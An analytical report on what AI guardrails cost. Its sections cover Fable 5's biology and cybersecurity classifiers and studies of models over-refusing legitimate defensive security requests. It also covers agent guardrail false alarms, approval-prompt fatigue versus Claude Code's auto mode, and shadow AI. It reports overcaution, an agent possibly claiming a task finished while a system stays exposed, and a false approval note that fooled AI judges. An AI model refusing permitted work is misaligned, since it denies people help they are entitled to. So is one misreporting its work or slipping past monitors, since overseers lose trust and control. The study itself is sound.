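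Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18 percent, which ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56 percent, which ranked 94th. These scores imply that Fable 5 refused between 38 and 44 percent of the questions and that Opus 4.8 answered most of those correctly. On exam questions, then, a wrongful block lost the whole answer unless a good fallback was in place, in which case it lost almost nothing.

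The loss was also concentrated in a few subjects. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, but counting refusals as failures lowered its score on the company's overall index only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8 percent of the tasks in its index, where Fable 5 still ranked first.

Blocks did more harm on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on long tasks, the testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone, compared with a 17.6 percent pass rate on tasks the safeguards diverted. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much switching lowered the pass rate.

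The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because of data retention, not wrongful blocks. Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions.

### The August update and later models

In August 2026, Anthropic released a new biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks across the company's products by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, help students with biology, and give doctors more support.

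That figure measures the fall in the number of fallbacks, so it does not show what share of harmless biology questions the classifier still flags. But it does help estimate the launch version's precision. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful research requests and dual-use ones, which could serve either good or harmful ends. If it misses few of them, then at least 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks in the tests concerned requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer, and the launch classifier's precision was at most about 15 percent by that standard.

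Anthropic also defines a false positive more narrowly than a user would, counting only flags outside the areas it means to block. Those areas include virology, toxicology and molecular design. If a vaccine developer asks a virology question and gets a weaker model, Anthropic counts the block as correct. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Scientists in those fields gained little from the 85 percent cut, even though their work is legitimate.

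Anthropic kept this policy when it released Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that questions about life sciences research and development still go to its Opus models. The company has also set up a programme that lets vetted scientists use Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. It had enrolled the first participants by then, but only US organisations could get access.

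The cybersecurity safeguards became looser too. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them, so the full 60 percent can't be attributed to a more accurate classifier.

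Meanwhile, the biology restrictions spread to another line of models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5 has no biology fallback, but the more capable Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable 5's. These classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so one false positive can affect many later answers. Switching back can trigger the classifier again if the original request is still in the conversation.

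### Refusals of defensive security work

Anthropic vets the scientists in its programme because a model cannot check who is typing. Telling a model that a request is authorised may even make it more likely to refuse, according to *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined 2,390 exchanges with AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them.

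These refusals came from the models' own training rather than a separate guardrail, but the user loses the same help. Earlier over-refusal benchmarks mostly used invented prompts. CyberSecEval 2, for instance, measured false refusals on synthetic hacking exercises, whereas these students were working under attack.

Requests that contained terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" had a refusal rate of 30.5 percent, 2.72 times the 11.2 percent for other requests. The rate also varied by task:

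| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models seem to have refused requests that resembled attacks in meaning, which is harder to fix than a bad word list. The percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained the security terms, so nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without them. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used the overall meaning of the request scored 0.827, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used only the security terms and statements of authorisation scored 0.572.

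Requests in which students stated their authorisation, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team", were refused 21.8 percent of the time, against 11.6 percent for other requests. This may be because students mentioned it mainly when asking for something sensitive. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent, which suggests that the statements themselves caused some of the refusals. However, the researchers describe rewriting the refused requests, so some of the fall may come from asking a second time. The 50 percent refusal rate for requests with both a security term and a statement of authorisation appears to rest on only about ten requests.

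A model has reason to distrust such statements because attackers make them too. In Ray's experiment, a false note about an administrator's approval led many AI judges to make the opposite mistake and miss attacks. A deployer can avoid both mistakes by taking the user's role from its own login system and ignoring what the user types about it.

The refusal rates are dated because they come from 2024 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They ranged from 6.6 percent for Llama to 19.5 percent for Claude. Campbell and colleagues found refusals by searching for typical phrases, and also counted vague, unhelpful answers. Newer models may do better or worse, but a deployer can easily repeat the test with a few hundred real requests from its own security team.

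### False alarms that stop agents

A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question. An agent may have to abandon the whole task, so researchers who study agents often measure completed tasks as well as false alarms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, did both. They gave simulated household robots 300 safe tasks, and also attacked the robots with instructions designed to make them cause harm, such as starting a fire. Some of their results, with GPT-4o planning the robot's actions, were:

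| Guardrail | Safe tasks wrongly stopped | Safe tasks completed | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 64.8% | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard, reading the plan and an image | 11.7% | 57.9% | 34.1% |
| Llama Guard, reading the plan only | 21.7% | 53.0% | 21.2% |
| EMBGuard, reading the plan only | 31.1% | 45.8% | 19.6% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

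Lost tasks rise with false alarms, but not one for one. EMBGuard wrongly stopped 31.1 percent of safe tasks, but completion fell by only 19 percentage points because the robot would have failed about a third of the tasks anyway. With RoboSafe, only 9 percent of safe tasks ran without interference, but the robot completed 11.3 percent, so it must have finished some of the tasks RoboSafe interfered with. RoboSafe can propose a corrected action instead of ending the task.

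When Llama Guard read only the user's instruction, before the robot had made a plan, it wrongly stopped 2.7 percent of safe tasks and held successful attacks to 20.1 percent. That is about as much protection as EMBGuard gave in the table, with less than a tenth of the false alarms. So although the table seems to show that safety requires false alarms, a deployer with a high false-alarm rate may simply have chosen the wrong guardrail or put it in the wrong place.

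False-alarm rates varied widely in other tests of agents in 2026, with some below 2 percent, others close to 30 percent, and a few much higher. Much of the difference comes from what triggers the guardrail. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied general rules about kinds of action, such as financial transactions and data exports, to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and similar tasks. The rules fired on 70.1 percent of successful attacks, but also on 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3 percent. An agent has to move money to pay a bill, so a rule triggered by payments will tend to flag legitimate work.

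Narrower checks interfere less. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports a guardrail that had a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent but corrected only 19.9 percent of the agents' failures. A check that rarely acts can easily have a low false-positive rate, so the rate means little without the share of violations caught.

Some checks stop unsafe actions and still let the agent finish its task. Zheng and colleagues tested three guards designed to stop unsafe writes. The agent finished safely in 74.4 percent of all cases with the guard that rechecked the relevant facts, 38.1 percent with the guard that compared version numbers, and 29.0 percent with the guard that reacted to any change. The last two were no better than the first at stopping unsafe writes.

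The measured loss from wrongful blocks also depends on which harmless tasks are tested. *StepGuard* (2026) tested several guards on more than one benchmark. On AgentDojo, the ShieldAgent guard reduced an agent's task completion from 89.7 to 85.3 percent. On AgentHarm, a benchmark about the misuse of agents, it reduced completion from 70.9 to 18.7 percent. A vendor that tested only on AgentDojo could honestly report a small loss, but a customer whose work is more like AgentHarm would find the product unusable.

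Results can vary just as much with the agent. *MirrorGuard* (2026) tested defences for agents that operate a computer through its screen. One strict defence wrongly stopped 22.2 percent of harmless tasks on average, but the highest rate for any defence with the agent UI-TARS was 84.6 percent. *MirrorGuard* counted wrongful stops because the unguarded agents finished almost no tasks within the benchmark's 15-step limit. A guardrail can't lower such an agent's completion rate by much, so a deployer could mistakenly conclude that the guardrail is harmless.

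The rates also count different things, such as single tool calls or whole runs. If a guard wrongly flags one tool call in 18 and its errors are independent, it will flag about 29 percent of harmless six-call runs, which is roughly the rate that *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* found. A vendor could count calls instead and report the same guard's false-alarm rate as below 6 percent.

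The lowest false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from small samples. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) tested five leading models on 50 harmless tasks, stopping a run whenever the agent's own safety review raised a flag. The false-alarm rates were 0 to 2 percent, which is at most one task per model. With one false alarm in 50, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10 percent.

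A similar problem affects estimates of lost work. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested a guardrail for Claude Code on 100 tasks that mixed legitimate work with harmful steps. With the guardrail, completion of the legitimate work fell from 49 to 42 percent. *AgentGuard* treats this as no evidence of a systematic loss because the difference was not statistically significant. But the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3, so they do not rule out a loss.

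The same experiment also shows why lost work is an incomplete measure. With the guardrail, the share of runs in which Claude Code did all the feasible legitimate work and avoided the harmful steps rose from 21.7 to 35 percent. A deployer who had to throw away any run that caused damage would therefore get more usable work with the guardrail. In ordinary traffic, harmful steps are rarer, so the gain would be smaller and the loss of legitimate work would matter more.

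### Whether blocked users leave

Wrongful blocks might hurt a company that sells an AI product most by driving customers away. In the Fable 5 case, Constantin describes jokes and interrupted sessions, but neither that account nor Anthropic's announcement of the August update includes a count of cancellations. Complaints are a poor measure of how many customers left, because people who complain about a product often keep using it and others leave without complaining.

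Anthropic could look for an effect in its own records, for example by checking whether biology users stayed longer after the August update than before it. The comparison would be hard to interpret because Anthropic had withdrawn the model for more than two weeks in June and changed subscribers' usage limits in July. People who kept their subscription but took the blocked work to another tool would also not show up as cancellations. A cleaner test would compare users who encountered a false positive with similar users who did not.

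Wrongful blocks can also cost users money. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges for a request that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything, and charges separately for the fallback model's answer. Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest.

The wider social harms are mostly presumed. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals favour attackers, who can use models without safety training while defenders at ordinary companies cannot. They also warn that a defensive agent could meet a refusal and leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished. Both claims are plausible, but the study analysed single exchanges with students. It measured neither effect and did not trace any refusal to a successful break-in.

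The benefit of Fable 5's biology block is uncertain in the same way. Anthropic tested what the model could do for an attacker, but its announcement does not estimate how many of the blocked requests came from attackers. Even if none did, the block may have been a sensible precaution. But the case for accepting daily interruptions from so many false positives rests on a judgement about a rare disaster.

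## Approval prompts and the disabling of controls

When a guardrail unnecessarily asks a user to approve an agent's action, it delays the user by a few seconds, far less than most wrongful blocks do. But a coding agent can take hundreds of actions in a session, and users who see too many approval prompts stop reading them or switch them off.

Most of the figures on how users respond to approval prompts come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, which asked for approval by default until August 2026. They suggest that prompts become less effective in stages. Frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, in which users approve out of habit. Users grant broad standing permissions to see fewer prompts, and some eventually turn the prompts off altogether. But the figures are separate snapshots and don't follow the same users from one stage to the next.

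### How approving becomes a habit

Nearly all prompts concern harmless actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions taken at OpenAI by Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex took 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can work without permission. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. OpenAI had a second AI agent review those 720 instead, and it approved 713. A user who approved all 720 unread would have agreed with that reviewer 99 percent of the time.

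Reading every prompt may not be worth the effort. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 of every million actions are violations that cost $1,000 each. If 7.2 percent of actions produce a prompt, as in OpenAI's sample, and every violation is among them, the user sees 720 prompts per violation. At ten seconds a prompt and $60 an hour, reading them costs $120. That is well worth it if the user always spots the violation, but if the user spots only one in eight, preventing a violation costs $960, almost as much as the violation itself. The user also does all the reading, while the employer bears most of the harm.

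Many prompts are hard to judge even for someone who reads them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py". The command looks like a routine installation step, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

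### What a 97 percent approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic thinks a rate that high means many users click through by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. OpenAI's reviewing agent approved 99 percent of the requests sent to it, so a careful person could plausibly approve 97 percent of Claude Code's. The rate may also have risen since March because newer models propose fewer commands worth rejecting.

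Anthropic's better evidence is a comparison with plans, which describe what Claude Code intends to do and which users can approve or reject before it starts. Users reject 39 percent of plans, so they evidently read some of what Claude Code shows them. But they reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design, so we can't infer from this figure how many commands they should reject. Plans are also written in ordinary language and come up once per task, whereas a command may be cryptic and one of dozens.

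### Standing permissions and bypass

A user who is tired of prompts can tell Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets it run some shell commands without approval. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules such as one allowing every command that begins with "python". A user might write that rule just to let the agent run its tests, but Python can run any program, including one the agent has just written, so Anthropic regards such a rule as essentially equivalent to allowing everything. If the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

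Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Because that figure combines a drastic step with a fairly mild one, it doesn't show how many people turned prompts off entirely. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, but a minority of heavy users could account for many of those sessions.

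OpenAI found the same behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that users switch to Codex's Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox and the prompts, and that a "sizable minority" had a rule allowing every command that starts with "python". One person had a rule that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its checks turned off. Both companies were introducing an automatic reviewer to replace the prompts, so both had a reason to stress how badly the prompts worked.

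In a small academic study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. The study also tested a prompt that limited each "Always Allow" to a stated boundary. Participants chose "Always Allow" more often with this prompt, but no single click gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool.

Broad permissions do so much damage because they remove useful prompts along with useless ones. Someone who grants them to avoid requests to run tests also loses the request that would have come before a mass deletion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had auto-approved the agent's actions. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31, including some of the 80. All the reports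 describe failures, so they don't show how often auto-approval ends badly.

Employers sometimes discover that approval prompts frustrate staff when staff start looking for ways to avoid them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, hated "babysitting" approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. One engineer started building a replacement that used a small AI model to approve the routine 90 percent of actions and sent sensitive ones to a colleague over Slack.

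Some people who turn prompts off still pay attention. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, writes that new users fully auto-approve about 20 percent of sessions and that people grant more autonomy as they gain experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, although The Decoder describes that increase as small. Some of these users probably watch the work as a whole instead of approving each step. That can be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, but it won't stop a command that destroys something in a second.

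### The experiment with planted commands

To test whether people notice dangerous approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran in either case.

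The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also counted the cases in which the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

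If every command in this experiment had needed approval from both auto mode's classifier and a human tester, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers were a poor backup because they stopped only 5 percent of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it caught.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it could have another cause, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by working faster.

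The 17 percent matters more because about five in six dangerous commands got through even before fatigue had much time to build up. Fewer prompts per session would therefore not have fixed most of the problem. Many testers may already have had the habit of approving prompts after years of clicking through similar dialogs. Others may not have recognised the command as dangerous, or may not have cared what happened to a test environment.

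That last possibility is the main reason to doubt that 13.6 percent applies to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and presumably wanted to finish the job. A developer whose company's database is at stake has more reason to read each prompt. But that developer may also have approved thousands of harmless prompts from the same agent and trust it more than a tester would. The rate for working developers could be much higher than 13.6 percent, but how much higher can't be determined from the experiment.

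Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it makes the product it was testing. It reported in its announcement that auto-mode users on its business plans complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped. A reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100 percent, so a fair comparison also needs the share of harmless commands each side rejected in the same sessions.

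### Where the automatic check does worse

The 89 percent applies to commands that were clearly dangerous. The 17 percent miss rate in the earlier worked example came from 52 real cases in which Claude Code overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so people doing real work did catch some of them.

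In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the limits of the job were not. A request to clean up old files, for instance, may not specify which ones. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81 percent of those that went too far, partly because it does not check edits to files inside the project. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70 percent of those that went too far and wrongly flagged 32 percent of the legitimate ones.

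Those tasks were designed to be hard, and no human reviewers worked on the same ones, so the results don't show whether people would have done better. Ji and colleagues also tested an early version, which Anthropic later improved. Still, a user who knows what the vague request meant has information that the classifier lacks. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

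### Comparing harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained harm graded 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested.

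This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if the manual checks work well.

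The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto-mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of all auto-mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. These flagging rates are invented, but without the real ones nobody can calculate the risk per session from Anthropic's figures.

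Auto mode sets aside very broad standing permissions, such as the "python" rule, but they stay in force under manual approval. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that never produced a prompt. If so, the comparison is useful evidence about manual approval as people actually configure it, but much weaker evidence about a person who reads every request.

Even so, Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default seems reasonable for routine coding. Ordinary users would match the classifier on obvious dangers only if the experiment were wrong by a factor of six. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans on August 14. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, though scripted runs and a configuration for health data still started in manual mode.

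Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite a catch rate of 13.6 percent. Someone who turns on manual review only occasionally, for work with obvious risks, as the Gusto engineer does, is much less likely to approve by reflex than someone who has to answer prompts all day.

### What users outside Anthropic's data do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's figures suggest. In a survey of 1,100 people in late April 2026, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 63 percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60 percent blocked agents from making unapproved changes to their systems. These results are compatible with Anthropic's data, because most people could rarely or never use bypass mode even if a quarter of sessions start in it, and someone who requires approval for every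 change may approve without reading.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked about the reading itself. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

| How they handle approval prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |
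| Read prompts carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim prompts | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Refuse blanket permission and want to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The 76.6 percent figure is the best reason not to read too much into a 97 percent approval rate. People who skim harmless requests and slow down for risky ones are using their attention well. But this works only if risky requests look risky, and a prompt that shows a short command to run a script gives the user little information for judging the risk. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something they hadn't expected.

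These answers probably make respondents look more careful than they are. Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is higher than 33.6 percent. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) interviewed 12 people and found that users often don't notice their lapses in oversight, so they can't report them in a survey.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour in a related task, code review. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, and their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

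Pooling all the reviews gives more weight to the people who reviewed most. Splitting each person's reviews into an early and a late half gives a smaller rise, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Yu and colleagues also could not measure the quality of the code. If the agents improved during those seven months, reviewers should have approved more and found less to comment on, so habituation and earned trust would look much the same in these data. Approval was still only 42 percent, so the reviewers were far from approving everything.

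Prompts are also only one way people supervise agents. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and describe them setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works. A deployer who looks only at approval rates will miss this supervision. But the test for a prompt is whether it stops irreversible actions, for which reviewing the result comes too late.

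### When people do read the prompt

A very different experiment suggests that people can do far better than 13.6 percent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language. Participants who had to approve or reject each action stopped 59.6 percent of the overreach and still let through 94.1 percent of the actions the task required.

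Much of the gap probably comes from the setting. Yan's participants had no task except judging 18 actions, and more than a third of those contained something to object to. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and faced one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Yan's result therefore weakens the claim that people can't review an agent's actions at all, but it doesn't refute approval fatigue.

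Yan also tested whether people would do better with fewer prompts. A second group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants stopped only about 40 percent of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach.

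The groups were not fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. The result still casts some doubt on the idea that asking less often is enough to restore attention. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, so they relaxed, although participants in all groups reported a similar sense of control.

### Browser warnings and a hospital alert

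Web browsers had the same problem years earlier. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The results only partly supported the belief, held by many experts, that users ignored such warnings. When Chrome warned that it could not verify a website's secure connection, users continued to the site 70.2 percent of the time, but Firefox users ignored a similar warning only a third of the time. Users ignored a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites in Chrome, and a tenth in Firefox.

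People heed some warnings and ignore others, depending on what the warning is about, how often it is wrong, and how it looks. Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning to steer users towards the safe choice, and the share who turned back rose from 37 to 62 percent. A deployer whose users approve almost everything may likewise be able to improve the prompt before giving up on it.

Chrome's high figure was also hard to interpret, for the same reason as Claude Code's 97 percent. The researchers, quoted by WeLiveSecurity (2013), explained that either users were ignoring valid warnings or the browser was annoying them with invalid ones. Misconfigured but harmless websites can also trigger the warning, and a user who continues to one of those has made no mistake.

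Hospitals have tried the opposite remedy, making an alert much harder to dismiss. Doctors who order drugs by computer see warnings about dangerous combinations, but they ignore many of them, especially those they consider clinically unimportant, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a stricter alert in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The alert appeared when a clinician tried to combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. One group got a "nearly hard stop" that essentially prevented the order, and the other got the usual warning.

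The strict alert worked better than the ordinary one. According to Penn Medicine, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2 percent of strict alerts, compared with 13.5 percent of ordinary ones. However, four patients in the strict group did not receive one of the drugs when they needed it. None were harmed, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months.

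The trial generated 342 alerts, roughly 200 of them in the strict group. If the ordinary alert would have stopped 13.5 percent of those orders, the strict one prevented nearly 90 more, or about 22 for each delayed treatment. Whether this benefit justified the delays depends on how many of those 90 orders would have hurt somebody, which is unknown. A deployer faces the same uncertainty when estimating the harm from a missed violation. The ethics board evidently thought the four known delays outweighed the benefit, which the trial had measured only in changed orders.

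## Whether blocking drives people to unapproved AI

An employee who is tired of blocks and approval prompts can leave the approved tool and paste the same text into a personal chatbot account. AI tools that people use for work without their employer's approval are called shadow AI. Shadow AI could be common even if blocking doesn't cause it, because people also choose unapproved tools for their speed, out of habit, or because their employer offers nothing else. Critics of blocking often fail to separate the claim that shadow AI is common from the claim that blocking causes it.

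The second claim matters more to a deployer choosing between logging and blocking, because the displacement term d in the cost rule depends on it. This term is the share of the harm that reappears somewhere unmonitored after a block.

### How common shadow AI is

The largest academic survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), in which Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 70 percent used free public tools and 42 percent used tools their employer provided, with some using both. A free public tool isn't necessarily an unapproved one, since 41 percent of employees said their organisation had no policy on generative AI and another 19 percent didn't know whether it had one. A better measure of shadow AI is the 44 percent who said they had used AI in ways that broke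 their employer's policies or guidelines.

Most of the other surveys come from companies with something to sell. BlackFog (2026), which makes software to stop data theft, found that 49 percent of workers used AI tools their employer had not approved. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports a survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations. *Lurking in the shadows*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes a survey by the news site Cybernews. The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 security leaders, rather than workers, in three world regions (Gartner, 2025), and ITPro reports the result on prohibited tools.

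| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI, 47 countries | Has ever used AI in ways that break policies or guidelines | 44% |
| BlackFog | 2,000 UK and US workers at firms with over 500 staff | Uses AI tools the employer has not approved | 49% |
| Cybernews, in Journal of Accountancy | Over 1,000 US employees | Uses AI tools the employer has not formally approved | 59% |
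| PagerDuty, in Janke | 1,250 office workers outside IT at large firms, four countries | Has used AI at work while believing the policy forbade it | 66% |
| Gartner, in ITPro | Cybersecurity leaders | Organisation suspects, or has evidence, that staff use prohibited tools | 69% |

These percentages can't be averaged. Cybernews counted any tool without formal approval, including tools at companies that have never made a rule. PagerDuty counted people who thought they were breaking a rule, even if they did so only once. Gartner counted organisations, so a company of 10,000 people where the head of security suspects one employee of using unapproved AI has the same weight as a company where everybody uses it. Janke also describes the 66 percent as a share of all office professionals in one place and as a share of workers who have used AI in another.

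Security vendors' figures need particular care because vendors benefit from alarming numbers and can choose wording that produces them. For example, Verizon's annual data breach report, as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), counts 45 percent of employees as regular users of AI on their company devices, "authorized or not". But Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents the same 45 percent as users of unapproved "shadow AI". Someone who uses only their employer's official assistant would count under the report's wording but not under the press release's.

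The Verizon report's more useful figure is that 67 percent of users on company devices reached AI services through accounts that did not belong to the company. That roughly agrees with a Gartner survey, described in Computer Weekly's *How GenAI is breaking traditional cyber security awareness tactics*, in which over 57 percent of employees said they used personal AI accounts for work. Neither figure measures how much sensitive data goes through those accounts. Verizon's would include someone who used a personal account on a work laptop to plan a holiday. Akamai reports that nearly half of AI use at companies bypasses corporate security, and its executive advises security leaders to govern AI continuously instead of trying to block it. Akamai sells security products, so it presumably stands to gain from that advice.

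Even after a generous discount for wording and sponsors, shadow AI is common.

### Why workers choose unapproved tools

Most shadow AI use in the Cybernews survey was not a reaction to a ban. Only 10 percent of employees said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI, while 59 percent used it. Even if everyone under a prohibition broke it, they would make up only about one in six shadow users. Among shadow users, 57 percent said their direct manager knew about it and supported it.

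Workers mostly cite convenience. BlackFog found that 60 percent of respondents thought unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped them work faster or meet a deadline. In PagerDuty's survey, 89 percent of those who used AI at work had first used it elsewhere, so many people arrive with a tool they already like. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes research by MIT's Project NANDA, which found that employees preferred consumer chatbots because they were flexible, fitted the way people worked and took no effort to start using.

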